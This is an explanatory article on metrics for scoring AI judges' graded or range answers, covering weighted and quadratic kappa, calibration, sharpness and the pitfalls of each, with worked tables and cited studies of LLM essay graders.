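# Agreement and scoring metrics for AI judgments given as ordered categories or ranges

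## Ordered answers and what can be measured about them

An ordered answer is a judgment on a ranked scale or within a range, such as a grade of 4 out of 5 for an essay, a risk rating of low, medium or high, or a forecast with a lower and an upper limit. People ask AI models for such answers when they want to mark student work, compare the output of other models, or forecast an event. Researchers evaluate the answers by comparing each one with a human rating or with what later happened, then summarizing the comparisons in a metric. Three families of metric are in common use. Measures of agreement, especially weighted kappa (which corrects for chance matches and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones), were developed in psychology and medicine, where two people often grade the same test or scan. Proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe,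 and measures of calibration owe much to meteorology.

Papers on AI judges often leave the choice of metric unexplained. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) surveyed 24 recent papers that used a large language model (LLM) to judge or evaluate, and found that their authors rarely stated how they handled ties, refusals and invalid outputs. Rao and Callison-Burch advise establishing what kind of answer the judge gives before picking a metric.

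### Four kinds of answer

- A single ordered category. The model reads an essay and grades it 4 out of 5.
- A probability distribution over ordered categories. For the same essay the model gives 5% to grade 2, 25% to grade 3, 50% to grade 4 and 20% to grade 5.
- A numerical range with a stated level. The model is 90% sure that a metropolitan area has between 10 and 30 million inhabitants.
- A range of probability for a yes/no event. The model considers it 60 to 80% likely that a bill will pass this year.

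When judges give only a single category, one who is torn between 3 and 4 and one who is certain of 4 may both answer 4, and no metric can distinguish them afterwards. A probability distribution over the categories preserves this uncertainty, and anyone who needs a single grade can still take the most probable one.

A single outcome can show whether a range for a quantity was right, but not whether a range for a probability was. A population count either falls between 10 and 30 million or does not, and the 90% is the share of such ranges that should contain the true value. A bill given a 60 to 80% chance of passing either passes or fails, and neither result falls within that range.

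### Two kinds of reference

Every accuracy metric compares the model's answer with a reference label, which may be another rater's opinion or an outcome that establishes the correct answer. *Assessing Agreement between Multiple Raters with Missing Rating Information*, a medical paper on tumour grading, divides agreement problems by whether a "gold standard" exists, meaning an infallible method for determining the quantity of interest.

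Essay grades can't be checked against a recorded outcome, such as a census count or a vote in parliament. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, had five open-weight models grade 24,728 school essays from 1 to 6 and compared the grades with a "human consensus score", which the dataset's makers produced by averaging several ratings or asking an expert to adjudicate. No later event will show that a consensus score of 4 should have been a 3, so when a model's grade differs from the consensus, either may be wrong, whereas a model that misses a recorded outcome is wrong. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, note that without a reference standard researchers can often assess only how consistent the ratings are, and hardly whether they are valid.

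A pooled label, such as the median of three raters' grades, has less random noise than one person's grade. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that a study may unfairly compare the LLM judge with the pooled label but compare the humans with one another's individual grades. The judge can then score higher than the humans without being the better rater.

### What an ordinal scale leaves open

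Grades and risk ratings lie on an ordinal scale, a set of categories with an order but no guaranteed equal spacing between them. An essay graded 4 is better than one graded 3, but the difference in quality may not be the same as between a 2 and a 1. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, describe the numbers on such categories as mere labels, so any distance between them is arbitrary, but note that analysts commonly assume equal distances anyway.

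The assumption can decide which of two judges looks better. Suppose judge A calls two low-risk cases medium, judge B calls one high-risk case low, and both get everything else right. If the categories are numbered 1, 2, 3, each judge's errors add up to 2. If they are numbered 1, 2, 5, because high risk is far worse than medium, the totals are 2 for A and 4 for B. With 1, 4, 5, they are 6 for A and 4 for B. All three numberings respect the order, and there is no reason in the scale itself to prefer one.

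Any metric that penalizes a two-category miss by a fixed multiple of the penalty for a one-category miss therefore assumes distances between categories that the scale does not specify. Averages also assume such distances, so Geijer and colleagues advise reporting only the median and the most frequent grade for ordinal data. Few people who evaluate AI graders follow that advice. Kucia and colleagues report the average signed gap between model and consensus, and in one prompt they instruct the model to treat the grades as equally far apart. That instruction may change how the model grades, but it cannot change how the human raters spaced their grades.

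Assigning distances between categories can still be legitimate. Vanbelle and colleagues give the example of fetal heart traces, which clinicians sort into normal, suspicious and pathological. Confusing normal with pathological is clearly more serious than confusing normal with suspicious, and treating the two mistakes alike is also a choice, and a worse one. Sometimes an institution sets the distances. An exam board that adds grades together treats the steps between them as equal, and an evaluator who does the same is following the rule that will determine whether students pass or fail. Where no such rule exists, the evaluator has to justify the distances.

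### The agreement table

When both the model and the reference give a single category, everything that one can learn from comparing them item by item fits into an agreement table, a square table that counts how often each category of one side met each category of the other. Vanbelle and colleagues show one for two human experts who classified 33 fetal heart traces:

| | Expert 2: normal | Expert 2: suspicious | Expert 2: pathological | Total |
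|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: normal | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Expert 1: suspicious | 0 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Expert 1: pathological | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 12 | 33 |

To evaluate a model, put the reference in the rows and the model in the columns. The diagonal holds the matches. Exact agreement is their share of all items:

$$\text{exact agreement} = \frac{\text{items on the diagonal}}{\text{all items}} = \frac{10+7+6}{33} = 69.7\%$$

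In all ten disagreements, Expert 2 chose a category one step more severe than Expert 1 did.

The row and column totals, called the marginals, show how often each side used each category. Here they differ because Expert 1 called 6 traces pathological and Expert 2 called 12. When the marginals differ, the two sides must disagree somewhere, but equal marginals are very little evidence of agreement, since two raters can each give ten essays the top grade without choosing the same ten.

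Exact agreement has two well-known weaknesses. First, it treats a near miss the same as a large disagreement, which matters more on finer scales. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three LLM judges gave the same grade on a five-point scale 59% of the time but came within one grade of each other 92% of the time. Second, it gives credit for matches that happen by chance. If the two experts above had assigned labels at random, each in the proportions shown by their marginals, they would still have matched on about a third of the traces.

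Chance-corrected agreement measures how far observed agreement exceeds the agreement expected by chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, the correct answer is "yes" for 10 of 100 items, so a judge that always answers "no" reaches 90% exact agreement but a chance-corrected agreement of 0. The correction is also large for real judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers or declares a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest chance-corrected agreement at 0.51, and it matched the reference on 84.9% of items.

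### Agreement and association

Association is the degree to which a judge puts items in the same order as the reference. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For example, if four essays have reference grades of 2, 3, 4 and 5, a judge that is always one grade too harsh gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1 because the order is identical, but exact agreement is zero because none of the grades match.

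Real LLM judges come uncomfortably close to this. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. The correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so by that measure the twelve were nearly interchangeable. Their average harshness differed by up to 219 points. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation, 0.53, yet Llama scored 40 points below the human reference on average and Sonnet 189 points below. (These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Like Spearman's, they stay the same if one judge subtracts a fixed amount from every score.)

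A uniform shift in scores doesn't affect how essays are ranked, but it can change many pass/fail results. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 and examined Amazon's Nova Lite, which scored essays 148 points too low on average. As a result, 56% of all essays passed by the human reference but failed under the model. Adding back the average gap, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, cut that share to 10%, though another 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed. A shift like this can easily correct much of the disagreement caused by harshness, but it can't correct a judge that ranks the essays in the wrong order.

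The opposite failure, in which the marks have the right average and spread but the wrong order, is easier to overlook. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, describe a marker who receives five essays worth 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 and returns the same five marks in reverse order. The average and spread match the reference exactly, but the rank correlation is −1. They found a milder version in their own data when they had five models mark 55 scripts of physics essays and averaged the marks. When the prompt included a marking scheme and example scripts with their marks, the average error fell from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, because the models had learned roughly where marks tend to fall. The rank correlation with the human marks was 0.09 before and 0.03 after, both indistinguishable from zero.

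The human markers barely agreed with each other about the order either (their average rank correlation was 0.05), so there was hardly any order for a model to reproduce, and the result doesn't show that the models cannot tell a good essay from a bad one. It does show that closeness can improve fourfold with no gain in order. On short exam questions, where the human marks were far more consistent, Yeadon and colleagues found that closeness fell sharply while order largely survived. A deliberately false model solution raised the models' combined error from 13% to 32% of the available marks, but the rank correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.77.

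Readers should therefore check whether a single figure for "agreement with humans" is a correlation. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of published studies, found that correlations were somewhat higher than weighted kappa values. This is expected, because correlation ignores differences in harshness between raters and does not correct for chance agreement.

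### Calibration and sharpness

Other properties matter for answers that contain probabilities, because a single event cannot show whether a probability of 70% was right. One is calibration. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a method calibrated if events that it declares to have probability *p* occur with relative frequency *p*. If a calibrated model gives 50 events a probability of 70%, about 35 of them happen. For ranges with a stated level, the test is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value. About 90 out of a hundred 90% ranges should contain it.

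Sharpness is how concentrated or narrow the forecasts are. A range of 18 to 22 million is sharper than one of 10 to 30 million, even if the true value is 25 million. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. One can therefore measure sharpness before the outcomes are known.

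A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being sharp. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster says "60%" on 40 of the days, 24 of which are wet, and "10%" on the other 60, 6 of which are wet. Both would get the same score on calibration alone, although only the second distinguishes days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely.

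The 2007 paper shows the same for ranges by simulating 10,000 forecasts. An ideal forecaster knew the current state of the simulated world, while a "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes and issued it every time. Their 90% ranges contained the outcome about equally often, 90.0% of the time for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one, but the ideal forecaster's ranges were narrower, with a width of 3.29 compared with 4.65. The paper therefore recommends looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. Calibration comes first because anyone can make a forecast sharper by narrowing it without knowing more. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point for machine learning, saying that a calibrated forecast can be uninformative if it lacks sharpness and that sharp forecasts are not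 trustworthy without calibration.

When the reference is an opinion, calibration means only that the model's probabilities match how often raters give each grade. If a model gives grade 4 a 50% probability on many essays and raters give half of those essays a 4, the model is calibrated to the raters. If the raters are too generous as a group, a perfectly calibrated model's predictions will be too generous as well.

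## How weighted kappa is computed and what it rewards

Weighted kappa grew out of a simpler statistic for categories that have no order. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced that statistic, now called Cohen's kappa, in 1960. It corrects exact agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed exact agreement, and $p_e$ is the exact agreement expected by chance, given the marginals. The numerator is the gain over chance, and the denominator is the largest possible gain.

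*Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) includes a table small enough to work through by hand. Two raters sort 25 items into the ordered categories A, B and C. The numbers in brackets are the counts expected by chance, each equal to the row total times the column total, divided by 25.

| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Rater 2: C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
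| Rater 1: A | 5 (2.88) | 3 (1.80) | 1 (4.32) | 9 |
| Rater 1: B | 3 (2.24) | 0 (1.40) | 4 (3.36) | 7 |
| Rater 1: C | 0 (2.88) | 2 (1.80) | 7 (4.32) | 9 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 12 | 25 |

The raters match on 12 items, so exact agreement is 0.48. Chance would give 8.6 matches, or 0.344. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.48 − 0.344) / (1 − 0.344) = 0.207.

Counting disagreements gives the same number. The raters disagree on 13 items where chance would produce 16.4 disagreements, and 1 − 13/16.4 = 0.207. In 1968 Cohen generalized this second form by giving each disagreement a weight:

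$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of items that the first side put in category $i$ and the second in category $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight, which is zero for a match. Linear weights equal the distance between the two categories, $|i-j|$. Quadratic weights equal its square, $(i-j)^2$, and give quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). If every disagreement has weight 1, the formula gives Cohen's original kappa. Many papers divide the weights by a constant so that the largest is 1, which doesn't change kappa because the constant cancels.

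All three kinds of weight depend only on how far apart the two ratings are, so the calculation for the 25 items fits in a few lines:

| | Observed | Expected | Weight: Cohen | Weight: linear | Weight: quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category apart | 12 | 9.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two categories apart | 1 | 7.2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Weighted sum, observed | | | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Weighted sum, expected | | | 16.4 | 23.6 | 38.0 |
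| Kappa | | | 0.207 | 0.407 | 0.579 |

(Warrens prints 0.84 and 0.62 as the observed and expected quadratic disagreements per item, where the table gives 16/25 = 0.64 and 38/25 = 1.52. The printed figures are weighted *agreements*. The final value of 0.579 is correct.)

The three kappas differ so much because the two raters have more one-step disagreements than chance would produce but far fewer two-step ones. Their kappa is therefore higher when the weighting puts more emphasis on large misses. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, expect the same order in many real datasets, with Cohen's kappa lowest and QWK highest. When all disagreements are one category apart, QWK is always higher than linear kappa (Warrens, 2012, *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa*), because squaring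 a distance of 1 leaves the observed sum unchanged while the expected sum grows.

The order of the three coefficients can reverse. Vanbelle's *A New Interpretation of the Weighted Kappa Coefficients* reanalyzes an example from Cohen's 1968 paper, in which two psychiatrists sorted patients into personality disorder, neurosis and psychosis. They agreed on 70% of patients but chose opposite ends of the scale for 10%. Cohen's kappa was 0.49, linear kappa 0.47 and QWK 0.45. A kappa of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret unless the author names the weights.

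### Linear weights

With linear weights, the weighted sums are total distances, so Vanbelle reads linear kappa as a comparison of average distances. In the 25-item table, the two ratings are 0.56 categories apart on average, compared with 0.944 expected by chance. The ratio is 0.593, and subtracting it from 1 gives a linear kappa of 0.407.

Linear kappa has a second interpretation, which is more useful when somebody will act on a threshold. A cut point splits the scale in two, for example between A and B. Ratings one category apart fall on opposite sides of one cut point, and ratings two categories apart fall on opposite sides of two. Adding up linear distances is therefore the same as counting the yes/no disagreements at every cut point.

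For the 25 items there are two cut points:

- A against B and C. The raters disagree on 7 items, with 11.24 expected, so the two-category kappa is 0.377.
- A and B against C. They again disagree on 7 items, with 12.36 expected, so the kappa is 0.434.

The pooled figure is 1 − (7 + 7)/(11.24 + 12.36) = 0.407, which is the linear kappa. In general, linear kappa is an average of the two-category kappas, each weighted by the disagreement expected by chance at its cut point. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, gives a short proof and credits the underlying result to Vanbelle and Albert.

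An example in the same paper shows how the average can hide weaker agreement at one cut point. Two pathologists graded 118 slides of the cervix on a five-step scale from negative to invasive carcinoma, and their linear kappa was 0.65. At the four cut points the kappas were 0.78, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.66. The lowest was at the cut between carcinoma in situ and carcinoma with early invasion, which separates cancers that have started to invade the surrounding tissue from those that have not. One pathologist placed 24% of the slides above that cut and the other placed 8.5%.

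A cut point gets a large weight in that average when both raters split the items about evenly there, and a small weight when nearly all items fall on one side, regardless of the cut's clinical importance. In the cervix data, the cut below the most severe category has only 6% of the total weight. Someone who intends to use a model's grades at a single pass mark can compute the two-category kappa at that mark instead.

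### Quadratic weights

Under quadratic weights, one miss of two categories costs as much as four misses of one, and one miss of three categories as much as nine. This can outweigh a large difference in exact agreement. Rapallo (2020), in *Analysis of the Weighted Kappa and Its Maximum with Markov Moves*, took an invented table of 33 items in four categories and enumerated all 644,850 tables with the same marginals. Of these, 1,527 had the same linear kappa as the original, 0.502. Their QWK ranged from 0.377 to 0.741. Here is one table from each end of that range:

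| | Lowest QWK | Highest QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 23 | 13 |
| One category apart | 4 | 20 |
| Two categories apart | 2 | 0 |
| Three categories apart | 4 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Linear kappa | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| QWK | 0.377 | 0.741 |

The first table scores much higher on Cohen's kappa, the second scores much higher on QWK, and linear kappa does not distinguish them. The first table's QWK is low mostly because of four cases, which contribute 36 of its 48 points of squared distance. If the categories are risk levels and those four are critical cases that a model rated low, QWK's heavy penalty is appropriate. If each category sends a case to a different department, the second table is much worse, since 20 of its 33 cases go to the wrong one.

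The usual statistical argument for quadratic weights is that they connect kappa to the intraclass correlation, as Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance in a set of ratings that comes from differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or from noise. On this reading, a QWK of 0.58 means that roughly 58% of the variance in the ratings reflects the items. Warrens (2014) notes that the equivalence is approximate and holds for large samples. It also assumes equal steps between the categories, so the argument is stronger for exam marks that a board will add up anyway than for labels such as "suspicious" and "pathological".

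### QWK from means, spreads and covariance

One can also calculate QWK directly from the two lists of ratings, without an agreement table. This form is more informative than the table because it separates the factors that raise and lower the score.

Number the categories 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write $x$ for the reference labels and $y$ for the model's answers. The observed quadratic disagreement is then the average squared error, as Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, point out. Like any average squared difference, it splits into parts:

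$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2 = s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (m_x - m_y)^2 - 2s_{xy}$$

The $m$'s are the two means, the $s^2$'s the two variances, and $s_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is positive when the two sides tend to be high on the same items. The disagreement to expect by chance has the same parts except the last, since ratings assigned at random have a covariance of zero. Dividing the first quantity by the second and subtracting from 1 leaves:

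$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (m_x - m_y)^2}$$

(The variances and the covariance here divide by $n$. With the more common $n-1$, the squared difference of means needs a factor of $n/(n-1)$, which de Raadt and colleagues include.)

In the 25-item table, Rater 1 has a mean of 2.00 and a variance of 0.720, Rater 2 has a mean of 2.16 and a variance of 0.7744, and the covariance is 0.44. QWK is 0.88 / (0.720 + 0.7744 + 0.0256) = 0.579, as before. The Pearson correlation is 0.589, so the differences between the raters' means and variances lower QWK by only about 0.01.

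Statisticians know the same formula as Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, which Lin proposed in 1989 for continuous measurements. Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square*, write it as the correlation $r$ multiplied by a penalty:

$$\text{QWK} = r \times \frac{2}{v + \dfrac{1}{v} + u^2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_x}{s_y}, \quad u = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x s_y}}$$

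The penalty factor is 1 when the two sets of grades have the same mean and the same spread, and smaller otherwise. So when the correlation is positive, QWK cannot exceed it. If a model gives every essay the same grade, its grades have no covariance with the reference grades and its QWK is 0, even if that grade is never far off.

Small mismatches lower the factor only slightly. If the spreads are equal and the model is half a standard deviation too harsh, the factor is 0.89, and at a full standard deviation it is 0.67. If the means are equal, the factor is 0.95 when one spread is 1.4 times the other and 0.80 when it is double. It doesn't matter which side has the larger spread.

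De Raadt and colleagues saw the effect when they simulated two raters scoring 200 items in five categories. They drew scores with a correlation of 0.80, shifted one rater's mean by half a standard deviation, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 9,200 runs, QWK was still within 0.10 of the correlation, a gap they considered too small to change a practical conclusion. But a shift of half a standard deviation would matter a great deal to anyone near a pass mark, so a report of QWK should also give both raters' means.

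Take the judge from the previous section that ranks four essays perfectly but marks each of them one grade too low. Cohen's kappa is −0.23, linear kappa is 0.33 and QWK is 0.71. A reader who saw only the last figure would hardly guess that every grade was wrong. (QWK has stranger blind spots than this, including some for matches in the middle category, which the next section covers.)

### What tuning to QWK rewards

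Developers often tune a model to score well on the metric used to evaluate it. Tuning for QWK favors models that use the whole scale, which can reduce accuracy.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) can differ between two models whose errors are the same size. For example, suppose three essays have reference grades of 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale. One model grades them 3, 4 and 5, and another grades them 1, 4 and 7. Each model is off by one grade on the first and last essays and right about the middle one, so any average of their error sizes is the same. But QWK is 0.80 for the model with the narrower spread of grades and 0.92 for the one with the wider spread. The wider grades have a larger covariance with the reference grades, which raises QWK more here than their larger variance lowers it.

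Uncertainty makes the conflict sharper. Suppose that a model's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the reference and the correct mean, and measure everything in units of the reference's standard deviation. Someone can now stretch or shrink the scores around their mean to any spread $s$. This changes neither the order of the essays nor the correlation, but it does change the other two figures:

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2rs}{1+s^2}, \qquad \text{squared error} = 1 + s^2 - 2rs$$

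Squared error is lowest at $s = r$, and QWK is highest at $s = 1$. Some values for $r = 0.7$, ignoring the rounding to whole grades:

| Spread of the scores | QWK | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every essay gets the average) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.658 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.700 | 0.60 |
| 1.4 | 0.662 | 1.00 |

The scores that minimize squared error have only 0.7 of the reference's spread, because a model with imperfect information does best to stay closer to the average. Stretching them to the full spread raises QWK from 0.658 to 0.70 and squared error from 0.51 to 0.60. In the last row, scores stretched to 1.4 times the reference's spread have the same squared error as giving every essay the average grade, but their QWK is slightly higher than that of the scores that minimize squared error.

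A common rule of thumb in automated essay scoring is to accept a QWK of 0.70 or more. The model in this example would fall short of that at its most accurate setting and just reach it after stretching, even though stretching adds no information about any essay.

The wider spread has legitimate uses, because scores that minimize squared error leave the ends of the scale nearly empty. If scores are normally distributed and the reference puts 10% of essays below a pass mark, the shrunken scores put only about 3% below it. A school that uses the scores to find pupils who need help might well prefer the stretched version, which flags the right number of pupils, though it doesn't always identify them correctly. A school that reports each score to the pupil as a best estimate should prefer the shrunken version. Haberman (2019), in *Measures of Agreement Versus Measures of Prediction Accuracy*, stresses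 that the two families of measure have different appropriate uses. QWK originated as a measure for two raters of equal standing, so exchanging the model and the reference leaves its value unchanged.

Interest in tuning to QWK grew with machine-learning competitions. Vaughn and Justice mention three on Kaggle that used it as their metric, for scoring essays, scoring short answers and grading diabetic eye disease from images. They then derived the linear model (one that predicts a grade as a weighted sum of features) that maximizes QWK on its training data. It is the ordinary least-squares model with all its weights divided by the QWK that the new model attains, which is 0.7 in the example above. The predictions then have exactly the same spread as the reference, and QWK equals the correlation.

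For a linear model, then, maximizing QWK instead of minimizing squared error raises QWK only by spreading the predictions more widely, without changing the order of any two items. If one grader was tuned to QWK and another to squared error, a gap of a few hundredths in QWK may not mean that either judges essays better. Comparing their correlations and standard deviations will show whether the gap is more than a difference in spread.

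Neural networks are more flexible, and for them the choice of training target can affect more than the spread. Pandit and Schuller describe a series of competitions on recognizing emotion from audio and video that switched its winning criterion from squared error to the concordance coefficient. Most entrants kept training their models to minimize error. Pandit and Schuller proved that a lower squared error does not guarantee a higher concordance, and proposed training targets that follow the coefficient more closely.

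QWK is awkward to train on because it is calculated over a set of essays, so the effect of one grade depends on the others. Do, Ryu and Lee (2024), in *Autoregressive Multi-trait Essay Scoring via Reinforcement Learning with Scoring-aware Multiple Rewards*, trained a language model to grade several traits of an essay, such as content and organization, and used QWK as the reward. QWK calculated over a batch would have given every essay in it the same reward, however well the model had graded each one. They therefore averaged it with a second QWK, calculated across the traits of each essay, and added a penalty based on squared error. Average QWK rose from 0.695 to 0.699 for the smaller of two models and from 0.702 to 0.705 for the larger. Both gains were statistically significant in a paired test across traits, but they are about a tenth of the gain from stretching alone in the example above.

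## Where weighted kappa misleads, and the alternatives

Much of QWK's odd behavior follows from its covariance formula. An item raises the covariance only if both raters score it away from their own averages, so matches near the average add little to QWK, however many there are.

### Matches in the middle category

On a scale with an odd number of categories, such matches can add nothing at all. Warrens proved that this happens whenever one side uses the categories symmetrically: the lowest as often as the highest, the second lowest as often as the second highest, and so on. QWK then does not depend on how many items both sides put in the middle category. Three tables in the same paper differ only in that count, written here as *m*:

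| | Rater 2: low | Rater 2: middle | Rater 2: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: low | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Rater 1: middle | 4 | *m* | 1 |
| Rater 1: high | 1 | 5 | 6 |

| *m* | Items | Exact agreement | Linear kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0.448 | 0.344 | 0.500 |
| 21 | 50 | 0.680 | 0.477 | 0.500 |
| 71 | 100 | 0.840 | 0.541 | 0.500 |

To see why, number the categories −1, 0 and 1. Rater 1 uses low and high 12 times each, so the mean of Rater 1's ratings is 0, and the covariance formula simplifies to:

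$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + \sum y^2}$$

An item that both raters put in the middle adds zero to every sum, so the sums are 11, 24 and 20 for any value of *m*, and QWK is 22/44.

Ordinary data can meet this condition. The 25-item table in the previous section does, because Rater 1 used A and C nine times each. If those two raters had also matched on category B for 75 more items, their exact agreement would have risen from 48% to 87%, but their QWK would have stayed at 0.579. Even when one rater's mean is only close to the middle category, matches there barely change QWK.

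In the most extreme of Warrens's three-category examples, two raters agree on 20 of 30 items, 17 of them in the middle category, and QWK is 0. Warrens recommends linear kappa, which is 0.198 in that case, for anyone who wants a single figure. QWK is defensible here, because agreement that 17 items are average is little evidence of whether the raters can tell weak items from strong ones. But many readers will take a QWK of 0 to mean that the grades hardly ever match.

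### When one category dominates

Something similar happens when nearly all items have the same grade, whichever grade that is. If the grades are renumbered so that this one is 0, both means are close to 0, so the simplified formula holds approximately and QWK depends on the few remaining items.

Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, give an example in which two raters score 1,000 items. They match on 996, nearly always with a 9, yet QWK is only 0.49. (The paper reports 99.8% agreement, but four pairs differ, so the correct figure is 99.6%.) Only five items contribute to the sums used to calculate QWK. Changing one 6 to a 9, so that one more pair matches, would raise QWK to 0.61.

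Researchers call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, or the prevalence paradox, prevalence being how common a category is. It is easiest to follow with two categories, where Cohen's kappa, linear kappa and QWK are all the same. Doewes and colleagues compare two sets of 200 yes/no judgments:

| | Balanced | Skewed |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say no | 90 | 170 |
| Both raters say yes | 90 | 10 |
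| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Exact agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the skewed set, two raters who said "no" at random 90% of the time would match on 82% of items. That leaves 18 percentage points for improvement over chance, of which the real raters gained 8. The drop in kappa is less paradoxical when we consider only the items that at least one rater called "yes". The raters agreed on 90 of 110 such items in the balanced set, but on only 10 of 30 in the skewed set.

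Kappa can be negative even when annotators usually agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates a system for extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two annotators rated the form of the system's summaries. They gave the same score 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart, but linear kappa and QWK were both −0.11. Fourteen summaries would be enough to produce these figures if both annotators gave the usual score to 11 of them, one annotator marked down two of the others, and the second marked down only the last, so that they never marked down the same summary.

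Prevalence can also reverse a comparison. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, studied chatbots that offer comfort in place of the practical help a user asked for, which they call goal displacement. Two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, rated its severity from 0 to 3, and a rating of 2 or more counted as displaced. Here is how well the judges agreed on 230 responses from each of two versions of the same model:

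| | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, displaced or not | 0.543 | 0.484 |
| Gwet's AC1, displaced or not | 0.783 | 0.869 |
| QWK, severity from 0 to 3 | 0.576 | 0.594 |

Cohen's kappa was lower for the newer version, indicating less agreement between the judges, but AC1, an alternative coefficient explained below, was higher. Together, the two coefficients imply that exact agreement rose from roughly 85% to roughly 90%, while the share of "displaced" verdicts fell from about 20% to about 11%. Kappa fell despite the higher exact agreement because there were fewer displaced responses to agree on. For the untuned base version of another model, OLMo-2, the verdicts were close to evenly split and the coefficients were nearly equal, at 0.462 and 0.453.

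With more than two categories, QWK also depends on where the dominant category lies on the scale. Doewes and colleagues took a real agreement table for essays graded 0 to 3, on which a scoring model had a QWK of 0.765 and exact agreement of 66%. They then rearranged the matches in two steps, keeping exact agreement the same. Moving matches from other grades to grade 1 lowered QWK to 0.599. They then swapped two counts on the diagonal so that the largest group of matches lay at the end of the scale, which raised QWK to 0.855.

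### Scale and sample size

These swings matter because institutions use QWK to decide whether to accept a scoring system. Doewes and colleagues attribute the usual threshold of 0.70 to Williamson and colleagues.

A system can cross that line without any change in the human ratings. When two people grade an essay, the exam board may add the grades, average them or take the higher one. Doewes and colleagues used each of these as the reference label to train three kinds of model on six essay prompts from a public dataset. Summed grades gave a higher QWK than averaged grades for every prompt and every kind of model. With ridge regression (a form of linear model) on the first prompt, QWK was 0.66 for averaged grades and 0.74 for summed ones, so the rule would reject the first system and accept the second.

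The likely cause is rounding. If the raters give 3 and 4, the sum is 7, but the average of 3.5 must be rounded to 3 or 4 to fit a scale of whole grades. The model's prediction loses detail in the same way. The larger numbers themselves have no effect, since doubling every score on both sides leaves QWK unchanged. A finer scale may therefore give a fairer picture of how closely the model follows the raters, but under a fixed threshold the difference counts as an improvement in the model.

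The effect depends on the weights. These are the results for gradient boosting, the best of the three kinds of model, on the same prompt:

| | Averaged grades | Summed grades |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.525 | 0.347 |
| Linear kappa | 0.609 | 0.599 |
| QWK | 0.714 | 0.784 |

Cohen's kappa falls on a finer scale because exact matches are harder to achieve. Linear kappa hardly changes, which Doewes and colleagues consider an advantage. They add that anyone who switches to it needs a new threshold, because 0.70 was meant for QWK.

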